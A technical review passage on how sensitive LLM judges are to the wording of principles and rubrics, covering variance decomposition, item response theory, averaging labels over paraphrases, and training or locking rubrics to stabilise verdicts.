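The problem also exists within a single principle that names several qualities. "Helpful, honest, and harmless" does not specify how to weigh the three, so two judges could agree about each quality and still choose different answers. An equivalent rewording does not specify the weights either, and each wording may lead a judge to weigh the qualities differently.

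### Principles with different content

Comparing verdicts under Weng and colleagues' strict and lenient policies directly measures how much a change of content affects the same judges. Each ratio in the table is the share of verdicts that changed between the two policies, minus repeat noise, divided by the excess flip rate under equivalent rewordings. For DeepSeek-V3.2, the ratio is (70.5 − 5.0) / 3.5, or about 19.

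| Judge | Strict to lenient, minus noise | Equivalent rewording, minus noise | Ratio | Ratio on clear records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 33.9 points | 7.6 points | 4 | 4 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 31.3 points | 3.6 points | 9 | 9 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 65.5 points | 3.5 points | 19 | 17 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 54.7 points | 1.1 points | Unreliable | 19 |

GPT-5.4-mini has no reliable overall ratio because the denominator, its excess of 1.1 points, is indistinguishable from zero, so the ratio could take almost any value. GPT-5.6 Sol has none because its excess is slightly negative.

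The policy-switch test used 200 records from ASSEBench, while the rewording tests also included records from R-Judge. The last column uses only clear ASSEBench records for both, though it still subtracts each judge's overall noise, and the ratios barely change. Sampling error affects the ratios more. On ASSEBench, DeepSeek-V3.2's excess under rewording could plausibly be from 1.0 to 6.2 points, which puts its ratio between about 11 and 65. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the ratio ranges from about 6 to 16.

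The ratios, which range from 4 to 19, also give reason to doubt the claim of "comparable strength". If we count only the equivalent rewrite that affects each judge most, the ratio falls to about 3 for Gemini 3 Flash, 5 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 7 for DeepSeek-V3.2. The effects become nearly equal only for Gemini 3 Flash, and only if every malformed reply counts as a flip.

The claim better fits small changes in content, such as replacing "must not" with "should avoid". The strict and lenient policies differed much more, and choosing policies that were closer together or further apart could probably produce a ratio of 2 or 50.

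ASSEBench's human labels provide a less arbitrary estimate of the gap. Its strict and lenient labels differ on only about 10% of the safety records. A change of that size would be about three times the excess that rewording caused on ASSEBench for GPT-5.4-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 or DeepSeek-V3.2. This is only an indication, because the human standards were not the same as the two policies, but a ratio of three is probably closer than nineteen to what a developer would see after moderately revising a policy.

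Human labels can't always show which principles are better. Clifford and colleagues had DeepSeek v3.1 and GPT-4o-mini each derive a constitution from PRISM, a set of conversations with human preferences. DeepSeek's principles included showing understanding of the user's concern, and GPT-4o-mini's included inviting the user to elaborate. With each model as judge, the constitutions reproduced 65.7% and 66.0% of the human labels. At those accuracies, the two sets of AI labels could differ on as many as 68% of comparisons.

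### Dividing the variance

Generalizability theory, a method from educational testing, puts these sources of variation on one scale. It treats a score as a sum of effects and estimates how much each effect varies. For an AI judge's labels, the sum could be:

label = overall average + item + judge + wording + (item × judge) + (item × wording) + (judge × wording) + remainder

Each term with a multiplication sign is an interaction, an effect that appears only in a particular combination. For example, the item × judge term is how much more one judge favours answer A on an item than would be expected from its general tendency and the other judges' labels.

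This division requires data from several judges and several wordings. Zhu points out that with one judge under one prompt, the judge's errors mix with real differences between items, and no calculation can separate them.

The following invented example has two judges, two wordings and four comparisons. Each number is the probability of answer A, in per cent.

| Comparison | Judge 1, wording 1 | Judge 1, wording 2 | Judge 2, wording 1 | Judge 2, wording 2 |
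|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 82 | 74 | 80 | 84 |
| 2 | 72 | 64 | 54 | 42 |
| 3 | 52 | 52 | 34 | 30 |
| 4 | 26 | 10 | 24 | 20 |

The overall average is 50. The average is 53 under wording 1 and 47 under wording 2, each 3 points from the overall average, so the variance due to wording is 3², or 9. The judges average 54 and 46, so the variance due to judges is 4², or 16.

Subtracting these averages leaves the interactions. Comparison 2 averages 58 overall and 63 under wording 1. The general effect of wording 1 accounts for 3 of the 5 extra points, and the other 2 belong to the item × wording term. Repeating this for every cell divides the total variance of 552 as follows.

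| Source | What it captures | Variance | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Item | Answers that both judges prefer under both wordings | 482 | 87.3% |
| Judge | One judge's general tendency towards A | 16 | 2.9% |
| Item × judge | Judges that disagree about particular items | 36 | 6.5% |
| Wording | Lean | 9 | 1.6% |
| Item × wording | Scatter that both judges share | 4 | 0.7% |
| Judge × wording | A lean that differs between judges | 1 | 0.2% |
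| Remainder | Scatter specific to one judge, and repeat noise | 4 | 0.7% |

The three wording terms add up to 14, and the two terms for judges alone add up to 52. Each cell has only one run, so an experimenter would need to repeat each prompt to find out how much of the remainder is noise.

A factor that explains little of the variance can change a noticeable share of hard labels. Wording accounts for about 3% of the variance here, but changing it flips one of eight verdicts (judge 2 on comparison 2). Changing the judge flips three of eight. Most of the variance comes from the large difference between comparisons 1 and 4, which doesn't affect whether a close comparison crosses 50%.

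For the same reason, the shares depend on the items. Without comparisons 1 and 4, the variance due to wording is still 9, but its share of the total rises from 1.6% to 5.1%. KR-20 depended on the items in the same way in Zhu's simulations. It is safer to compare the variance due to wording directly with the variance due to the judge.

If two verdicts, each coded as 0 or 1, differ with probability *f*, the variance between them is *f*/2, so flip rates can be converted to this scale. For GPT-5.4-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek-V3.2, the average flip rates from Weng and colleagues give variances of roughly 0.068 for the choice of judge, 0.021 for repeat noise and 0.014 for wording. Repeat noise contributes more than wording on average only because GPT-5.4-mini and DeepSeek-V3.2 are noisy. For Claude Haiku 4.5, wording contributes about five times as much as noise.

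The effects of wording also seem to differ between judges. GPT-5.4-mini was most sensitive on records about operational and ethical risks, Claude Haiku 4.5 on privacy and operational risks, and DeepSeek-V3.2 on unauthorized access. These differences are part of the remainder in the table, so an experiment with one judge can't show how far its results apply to other judges.

An analysis of several principles needs one more level, because each principle has its own wordings (statisticians call this nesting). The variance among wordings of one principle measures the effect of wording, and the variance among the averages of different principles measures the effect of content. The variance among averages also includes some of the wording variance (a third of it with three wordings per principle), which the experimenter has to subtract.

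Ba and colleagues come close to this division for pairs of answers. They express the log-odds that judge *j* gives to answer A on item *i* under condition *c* as:

log-odds = *a*ⱼ*q*ᵢ + *b*ⱼ + *δ*c + *κ*ⱼc + error

Here *q*ᵢ is the panel's shared preference on item *i*, and *a*ⱼ is how strongly judge *j* follows it. The judge's general tendency towards A is *b*ⱼ, the effect of the condition on all judges is *δ*c, and its additional effect on judge *j* is *κ*ⱼc. The conditions include swapping the order of the answers and using a stricter rubric, so *δ*c mixes the effects of position and content and does not measure the effect of equivalent wording.

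An experimenter could use certified paraphrases as the conditions instead, but the model would need an added term for the interaction between items and conditions. Without it, a paraphrase that pushed some labels towards A and others towards B would appear mostly as error.

### Judges as measuring instruments

Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, used a different model from educational testing to separate the quality of a text from the behaviour of the judge. Item response theory normally estimates a student's ability from answers to questions of varying difficulty. Here the text takes the student's place and each version of the prompt takes the place of a question:

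probability of a rating of at least *k* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*α*(*θ* − *β*ₖ)))

The estimated quality of the text, *θ*, is the same for all versions of the prompt. Each version has its own *α*, which describes how sharply the ratings respond to quality, and its own thresholds, *β*ₖ, for how good a text must be to get each rating. Suppose *α* is 2 and a text is at the threshold for a 4, so it has a 50% chance of getting at least a 4. If a new wording raises that threshold by 0.2, the chance falls to 40%.

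Choi and colleagues tested seven judges at temperature 0 on summaries, dialogues, general answers and images. Each judge saw the original prompt, a version with typos, one with extra line breaks and one with synonyms for five verbs or adjectives. The researchers left out reworded sentences and reordered rubrics because they consider these new measuring instruments. On that view, differences between full paraphrases would not count as a judge's inconsistency. But two instruments presented as measuring the same thing should still give the same readings, and certification is meant to establish that they measure the same thing.

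The stability measure is based on how much estimated quality varies among the texts that received each rating. The coefficient *C*v is the standard deviation of this spread across the four prompts divided by its mean, and values up to 0.10 are acceptable. A second statistic, *ρ*, is the share of the variation in estimated quality that is not estimation error, and it should be at least 0.70. GPT-4o met both standards on six of the fourteen text criteria, while Qwen3 30B did not meet both on any. No judge met the *C*v standard on any image criterion, where *C*v ranged from 0.16 to 1.32.

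*C*v can't be converted into a flip rate. If a new wording moved every 2 to a 3 and every 3 to a 4, the same texts would still be grouped together, and *C*v would be zero even though every rating had changed. *C*v also combines the effects of synonyms with those of typos and line breaks, so it doesn't isolate the effect of equivalent wording.

Zhu criticises how Choi and colleagues interpret *ρ*. They treat a low value as a sign that a model lacks the "fundamental capability to serve as a judge", but *ρ* also falls when the texts are similar in quality. In their own results, it also depends on the rating scale. When GPT-4o rated how natural dialogue was, *ρ* was 0.57 on a three-point scale and 0.95 on a five-point scale.

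Detailed instructions often made judges more stable. GPT-4o's *C*v for naturalness fell from 0.28 to 0.10 with detailed instructions, and then to 0.01 when it also reasoned before answering. But Llama 4 Scout's *C*v on the same criterion rose from 0.33 to 0.44 with the detailed prompt, then fell to 0.09 with reasoning.

The study also compared judges with people and found that their ratings of individual texts correlated weakly to moderately, at 0.2 to 0.5. It measured stability and agreement with people in different units, so it can't show whether instability or disagreement is the larger problem.

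### Whether wording flips gather on contested items

Wording variance is harder to compare with human disagreement if both occur on the same items. Rewording a principle is most likely to change the judge's label when the judge finds the two responses nearly equal. If people also tend to disagree about those pairs, the label changes should be concentrated on the items where people disagree.

Suppose people disagree about 200 of 1,000 comparisons, and rewording a principle flips 50 labels. If all 50 flips fall among those 200, they do limited harm, because informed people could defend either label. If the flips are spread evenly across all the comparisons, 40 fall where people agree, and in each of those cases one of the two wordings gives the wrong label.

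Some results suggest that instability and disagreement go together. *Jagged Judges* found a link between a divided jury and unstable verdicts. Ba and colleagues gave each item a risk score that combined a panel's uncertainty, the mismatch between its members, and their sensitivity to changed conditions. On Chatbot Arena, the panel disagreed with the human choice on 19.5% of items in the less risky half, which implies about 49% in the riskier half. Because the score combines three signals, the result doesn't show how much sensitivity to conditions contributed.

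The most direct evidence points the other way. Weng and colleagues compared excess flips under equivalent rewordings on clear and ambiguous records:

| Judge | Clear records | Ambiguous records |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 2.7 points | 3.8 points |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.3 points | 4.0 points |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 3.7 points | 3.3 points |

Rewording a policy changed verdicts on ambiguous and clear records at nearly the same rate, with differences of about one point or less. Switching from the strict policy to the lenient one changed verdicts more often on ambiguous records than on clear ones, by 3 to 20 points. Weng and colleagues conclude that sensitivity to rewording depends on the judge rather than the record.

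That conclusion may be too strong. Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek-V3.2 judged only 50 ambiguous records each, so the test could have missed a difference of several points. A record also counted as ambiguous if its human label changed with the standard, which is different from informed people disagreeing under one standard. When annotators classified records as clear or ambiguous themselves, their kappa was 0.64. Any misclassified records would make the two groups look more alike than they are.

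The small overlap between the judges' flips, less than a fifth for any pair, doesn't settle the question either. If two judges each flipped on 15% of records at random, both would flip on only about 8% of the records where at least one did, so some pairs may overlap more than they would by chance.

The preference items in *JudgeSense* could provide a better test, since they have both human votes and reworded instructions. If rewording flips labels more often on contested items, agreement should fall more on the comparisons that divided the voters than on the unanimous ones. Only about 33 of the 130 comparisons divided the voters, so the result would be imprecise for any single judge, but pooling the twenty judges could show whether there is a large difference.

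## Averaging labels over several wordings

A developer who finds that labels depend on a principle's wording can average the labels from several wordings. How much this helps depends on whether the wordings shift labels in a consistent direction or at random, and on how many of the judge's errors occur under every wording.

### One wording for the whole set

Suppose each equivalent wording of a principle shifts the probability that the judge gives to courteous answers, such as the second letter to the landlord. The shifts average zero and have a standard deviation of 3 percentage points, an invented figure. If a developer labels 10,000 comparisons with one wording, the labels are typically off by about 3 points, all in the same direction. Labelling a million comparisons doesn't reduce this error, because each new label is biased the same way. A preference model trained on these labels learns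 to score courtesy slightly too high or too low. Zhu likewise argues that deploying a judge to mark answers means committing to one phrasing and inheriting its variance.

Drawing a wording at random for each comparison makes the lean vary from label to label, so some labels favour courtesy too much and others too little. Over 10,000 comparisons, the random draws move the average by only about 3/√10,000 = 0.03 points. The average lean of the wordings in the pool remains. With sixteen wordings it is typically 3/√16 = 0.75 points, and only adding wordings reduces it.

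When a wording is drawn at random for each comparison, each label still has the bias and noise of its wording. The averaging happens when the developer trains the preference model. If two near-identical comparisons have labels of 0.58 and 0.47, the prediction that fits them best is the midpoint, 0.525.

Scatter in the labels acts like noise under either design if it is unrelated to the content of the answers. But if a wording makes the judge harsher only on medical answers, the preference model can learn the same bias.

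### Several wordings for each item

A developer can also label every comparison under several wordings and average the results. If five wordings give the blunt letter probabilities of 0.58, 0.47, 0.55, 0.61 and 0.49, the averaged label is 0.54.

Let *σ*² be the variance of the error in a single label, and let *r* be the correlation between the errors under any two wordings. Adding up *k* labels gives *k* variances and *k*(*k* − 1) covariances of *rσ*² each. Dividing by *k*² gives the variance of the mean:

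(*kσ*² + *k*(*k* − 1)*rσ*²) / *k*² = *σ*² × (*r* + (1 − *r*)/*k*)

With *r* = 0.6 and *k* = 5, the factor is 0.6 + 0.4/5 = 0.68. Averaging over five wordings therefore leaves 68% of the error variance and reduces the typical error by about 18%. The table gives the percentage of variance that remains for other values of *r* and *k*.

| Wordings per item | *r* = 0.3 | *r* = 0.6 | *r* = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
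| 1 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 65 | 80 | 95 |
| 5 | 44 | 68 | 92 |
| 10 | 37 | 64 | 91 |
| No limit | 30 | 60 | 90 |

The correlation *r* is the share of the error common to all the wordings, and averaging does not remove that share. Most of the possible gain comes from the first few wordings.

The same formula gives the number of independent labels that would be equally precise, *k*/(1 + (*k* − 1)*r*). Five labels with *r* = 0.6 are as precise as about 1.5 independent ones. *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of labelling for online shops, applied this formula to a panel of 21 judge configurations. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.36, so the panel was equivalent to about 2.6 independent votes. The correlation was 0.53 between configurations from the same model family and 0.34 between configurations from different families. *SynthAVE* concludes that a new prompt adds little compared with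 a new model family.

Rewording a prompt also doesn't make different judges' errors more independent. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) had nine judges label 1,000 items under several conditions, including a reworded prompt and a reversed order of labels. The panel was equivalent to between 1.94 and 2.18 independent votes in every condition. The lowest value came when the judges reasoned in writing before labeling.

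Using five wordings per comparison also requires five times as many calls to the judge. When new comparisons are easy to collect, a developer may do better to label five times as many comparisons, using one randomly chosen wording for each. Averaging makes more sense for a fixed collection, such as a test set, where each label matters individually.

### Constitutional AI's sixteen principles

Constitutional AI was an early method that used many principles instead of one. Bai and colleagues reported in 2022 that drawing from sixteen principles made their preference model "notably more robust", but they described this as a qualitative finding and gave no figures. They did measure the effect of adding principles in the supervised phase, where the model revised its own answers, and found no significant change in harmlessness scores. They expected a longer list to produce more varied revisions,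 which would help the later training.

The finding is sometimes relevant to rewording only by analogy, because the list varies content much more than wording. Only one pair comes close to being equivalent: the first and fourteenth principles, which appeared in the landlord example. Three other pairs are loosely similar:

- Two principles ask for the more ethical response and rule out toxic, racist and sexist ones, but only one of them mentions illegal and violent behaviour.
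- Two are about manner. One asks for a friendly and "socially acceptable" answer, the other for a thoughtful, respectful and cordial one.
- Two appeal to what a wise and ethical person would say, but only one also asks which response is less harmful.

None of these three pairs would pass the six-dimension check. The remaining principles clearly differ. For example, the judge should choose the more family-friendly response under one and penalise preachiness under another. The sixteen texts therefore contain about fifteen different principles.

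The greater robustness may have come from averaging over principles that cover different parts of what "harmless" means. A judge given a principle about cordiality favours the courteous letter to the landlord, while a judge given one about illegal activity has little reason to prefer either letter. Averaging probably also cancels some of the bias from wording, but the experiment can't show how much.

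### Five wordings compared with human scores

Subasic and colleagues averaged over actual paraphrases. On the three datasets with public human ratings, they combined the scores from five wordings in four ways and calculated each result's correlation with the human scores. The first two rows of the table are for single wordings.

| Method | Upheld | Topical-Chat | LLM-Arena |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original wording | 0.42 | 0.47 | 0.49 |
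| Best single wording | 0.44 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| Most common score | 0.47 | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| Average score | 0.54 | 0.55 | 0.54 |
| Score given by more than half | 0.63 | 0.62 | 0.55 |
| More than half, otherwise the average | 0.61 | 0.51 | 0.52 |

They recommend using the score given by more than half of the wordings, which they call the plurality. But this method gives no score when there is no majority, and on rating tasks only 59% of cases had one. Its correlations therefore appear to come from the easier items. The last method keeps every item by using the average when there is no majority, but it beat plain averaging on only one of the three datasets. Averaging is the safer choice because it improved on the original wording everywhere and discards no items.

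Averaging over the five wordings raised the mean correlation with human scores from 0.46 to 0.54, which is about the improvement expected when the labels are correlated. If the original wording is typical of the five, the averaging formula implies that scores under any two wordings correlate at about 0.65. Adding more wordings would then raise the correlation with human scores to at most about 0.57.

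The experiment lacks an important control, which is five repeats of a single wording. Subasic and colleagues acknowledge that some of the gain may come from judging each item repeatedly rather than from varying the prompt. How much varying the prompt adds depends on how much of the error is specific to each wording. Suppose 60% of the error variance is common to all wordings, 20% is specific to each wording and 20% is repeat noise. Averaging over five wordings would leave 60 + (20 + 20)/5 = 68% of the variance, while averaging over five repeats of one wording would leave 60 + 20 + 20/5 = 84%. If only 5% were specific to each wording and 35% were noise, five repeats would leave 72%, and five wordings would still leave 68%.

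Some judges are noisy even when the question stays the same. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) had GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini score answers to 29 questions over 50 trials, and differences between runs on the same question accounted for 44.7% of the variance in scores. Subasic and colleagues used a temperature near zero, where repeats are almost identical and averaging them would achieve little. A fairer comparison for averaging over wordings would be to average repeats of one prompt at a temperature of 0.7, where they found that repeats disagreed about as much as paraphrases did.

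Subasic and colleagues also conclude that varying the prompt may contribute more to reliability than varying the model, the opposite of what *SynthAVE* found. One possible explanation is that scores from a single model agree partly because they share the same errors, which makes them look more reliable than they are. Subasic and colleagues themselves caution that their five judgments may not be independent.

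### Fewer calls with a classifier

To reduce the number of calls, Subasic and colleagues trained a small classifier to predict whether the verdict under the original wording would match the consensus of all five wordings. If it predicts a match, the developer keeps the first verdict, and otherwise runs the other wordings. They report that this takes about two calls per item instead of five and recovers 86% of the decisions from full aggregation.

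The figure of two calls depends on a mistake in the calculation. The classifier correctly recognises 69.42% of *stable* items, those whose first verdict matches the consensus. Subasic and colleagues treat this as the share of *all* items that need only one call:

0.6942 × 1 + 0.3058 × 4.247 = 1.99

Finding out whether there is a consensus takes 4.247 calls on average. On rating tasks, only 44% of items are stable. The classifier correctly marks 69.42% of those as stable, and wrongly marks about 15% of the unstable 56% as stable too. These items make up 39% of the total and need one call each, while the rest need an average of 4.247, so the expected number of calls is 0.39 × 1 + 0.61 × 4.247, or about 3.0. Two calls would be realistic for yes-or-no questions, where the first verdict matches the consensus 94.7% of the time, but aggregation matters least for those questions.

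The classifier also has to learn from items the judge has already labelled under all five wordings. Subasic and colleagues trained theirs on 369,625 examples, so the classifier saves work only after a large initial round of labelling.

### Training a judge on varied rubrics

Another approach is to train the judge to be less sensitive to wording, which requires no extra computation when it labels. Lim, Choi and Kim (2026), in *Reliable to Expressive*, trained a 12-billion-parameter safety judge on about 28,000 examples with fixed rubrics and 27,000 with case-specific rubrics. GPT-4.1 wrote the case-specific rubrics after seeing the request, the response and the correct label, and a separate check discarded any that didn't lead to that label. The first two rounds of training used only fixed rubrics. The share of case-specific rubrics then rose by ten percentage points each round, reaching 80%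 in the tenth.

The test used 520 financial items under three rubrics, and the researchers measured the range, the gap between a judge's highest and lowest accuracy.

| Judge | Accuracy under the three rubrics | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B, before training | 85.19–91.35% | 6.16 |
| Trained on fixed rubrics only | 91.72–93.16% | 1.44 |
| Trained on both kinds, mixed from the start | 89.24–92.84% | 3.60 |
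| Trained on both kinds in stages | 94.12–94.88% | 0.76 |
| gpt-oss-20B, without this training | 90.96–92.31% | 1.35 |

Most of the improvement came from ordinary training on fixed rubrics. Adding varied rubrics from the start made the judge less stable, but phasing them in reduced the range from 1.44 to 0.76, a difference of three or four items out of 520.

The three rubrics differ in meaning as well as wording. Under one, the judge checks whether the response carries out a harmful behaviour; under another, whether it violates a stated policy; and under the last, whether it helps an attacker reach a malicious goal. The researchers used the same human labels for all three, so a judge that had learned to recognise unsafe financial answers and ignored the rubric would also have a small range. The training may encourage judges to ignore the rubric, because each varied rubric was written to support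 the label its item already had. To reward a judge for reading the rubric, the training set would need items whose correct label changes with the rubric.

A range of accuracies also hides flips that cancel out. From the policy rubric to the attacker rubric, the staged judge's accuracy rose by 0.76 points, or about four items, but its detection of unsafe responses rose from 92.79% to 95.65%, or about nine of the 312 unsafe items. The judge must therefore have got about five more of the safe items wrong. At least 14 verdicts changed, or 2.7% of the total, and the published accuracies are compatible with as many as 11% changing.

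### Fixing the rubric as a specification

A developer can also settle the interpretation once and reuse it. *From Rubrics to Reliable Scores* (Hong, Yao and colleagues, 2026) presents RULERS, a system that does this for scoring texts. A language model first turns the rubric into a checklist of twenty items, with descriptions of the score levels and rules about evidence. The system then locks this specification and records a hash, a digital fingerprint that reveals any later change. For each text, the judge marks every checklist item as absent, partly present or clearly present and supplies quotations, which a program checks against the text. A statistical model fitted to 200 human-scored examples then converts the results to the scale used by the human scorers.

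Hong and colleagues tested the system with GPT-4o-mini using an original rubric, a version with the score levels in reverse order, and a paraphrase. Agreement with human scores stayed fairly stable, and varied less than it did for methods that gave the judge the rubric directly. Hong and colleagues didn't report how many individual scores changed. Some of their paraphrases are loose, such as "distinct clarity and flawless reasoning" for "crystal clear and completely logical".

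Without locking, the weighted kappa between the system and human raters fell by 0.02 to 0.07 on all four datasets. The standard errors without locking were 0.02 to 0.05, so the main evidence is that kappa fell on every dataset. This comparison measures accuracy under the usual rubric, not stability when someone rewords it.

Locking a checklist keeps the interpretation the same from item to item, but that interpretation may not be typical. When Hong and colleagues compiled each rubric three times, the checklists kept nearly the same traits but differed in the evidence they required. For one dataset, the number of checklist items needing a sentence-level quotation averaged 11.7, with a standard deviation of 7.2. The locked checklist's lean affects every score, just as a single wording's lean does. The final fitting step can correct a tendency to be too strict or lenient, but it needs human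 scores.

*ExecRubrics* (2026) converts rubrics into scoring programs that run without a language model, so a given program always gives the same text the same score. On all three benchmarks tested, its best versions recovered human preferences better than a baseline that used the rubric in ordinary language. Rewording a rubric can still change the program a model writes from it, but has no effect once the program is written.

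### What averaging can't repair

If every wording shifts the labels in the same direction, the average shifts that way too. In the earlier test of whether to recommend using a tool, nearly every model would still have been reluctant after averaging over the five ordinary rewordings. Adding other models helps only partly. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) calculated that a panel of ten judges was equivalent to only 3.5 independent ones, even when all ten agreed. Neither model family nor prompt style explained the judges' shared errors.

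Averaging over paraphrases doesn't fix an unclear principle. Paraphrases of "helpful, honest, and harmless" might give the landlord comparison a very steady average label of 0.54, but that number reflects how one judge happened to weigh helpfulness against harmlessness. Clifford and colleagues found that models often apply the same principle differently. The developer has to decide which quality matters more and write that into the principle. Locking doesn't remove the need for this decision either, and Hong and colleagues acknowledge that a vague rubric can remain vague after it is compiled.

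Low variation between wordings can conceal such faults. *SoK* (2026), a review of methods for grading legal answers, warns that a poor rubric can cause the same error in every grade, making the grades consistent but wrong. It recommends first testing the judge and rubric together on answers with known correct outcomes. Unlike comparing wordings, this test can expose an error that occurs under all of them.
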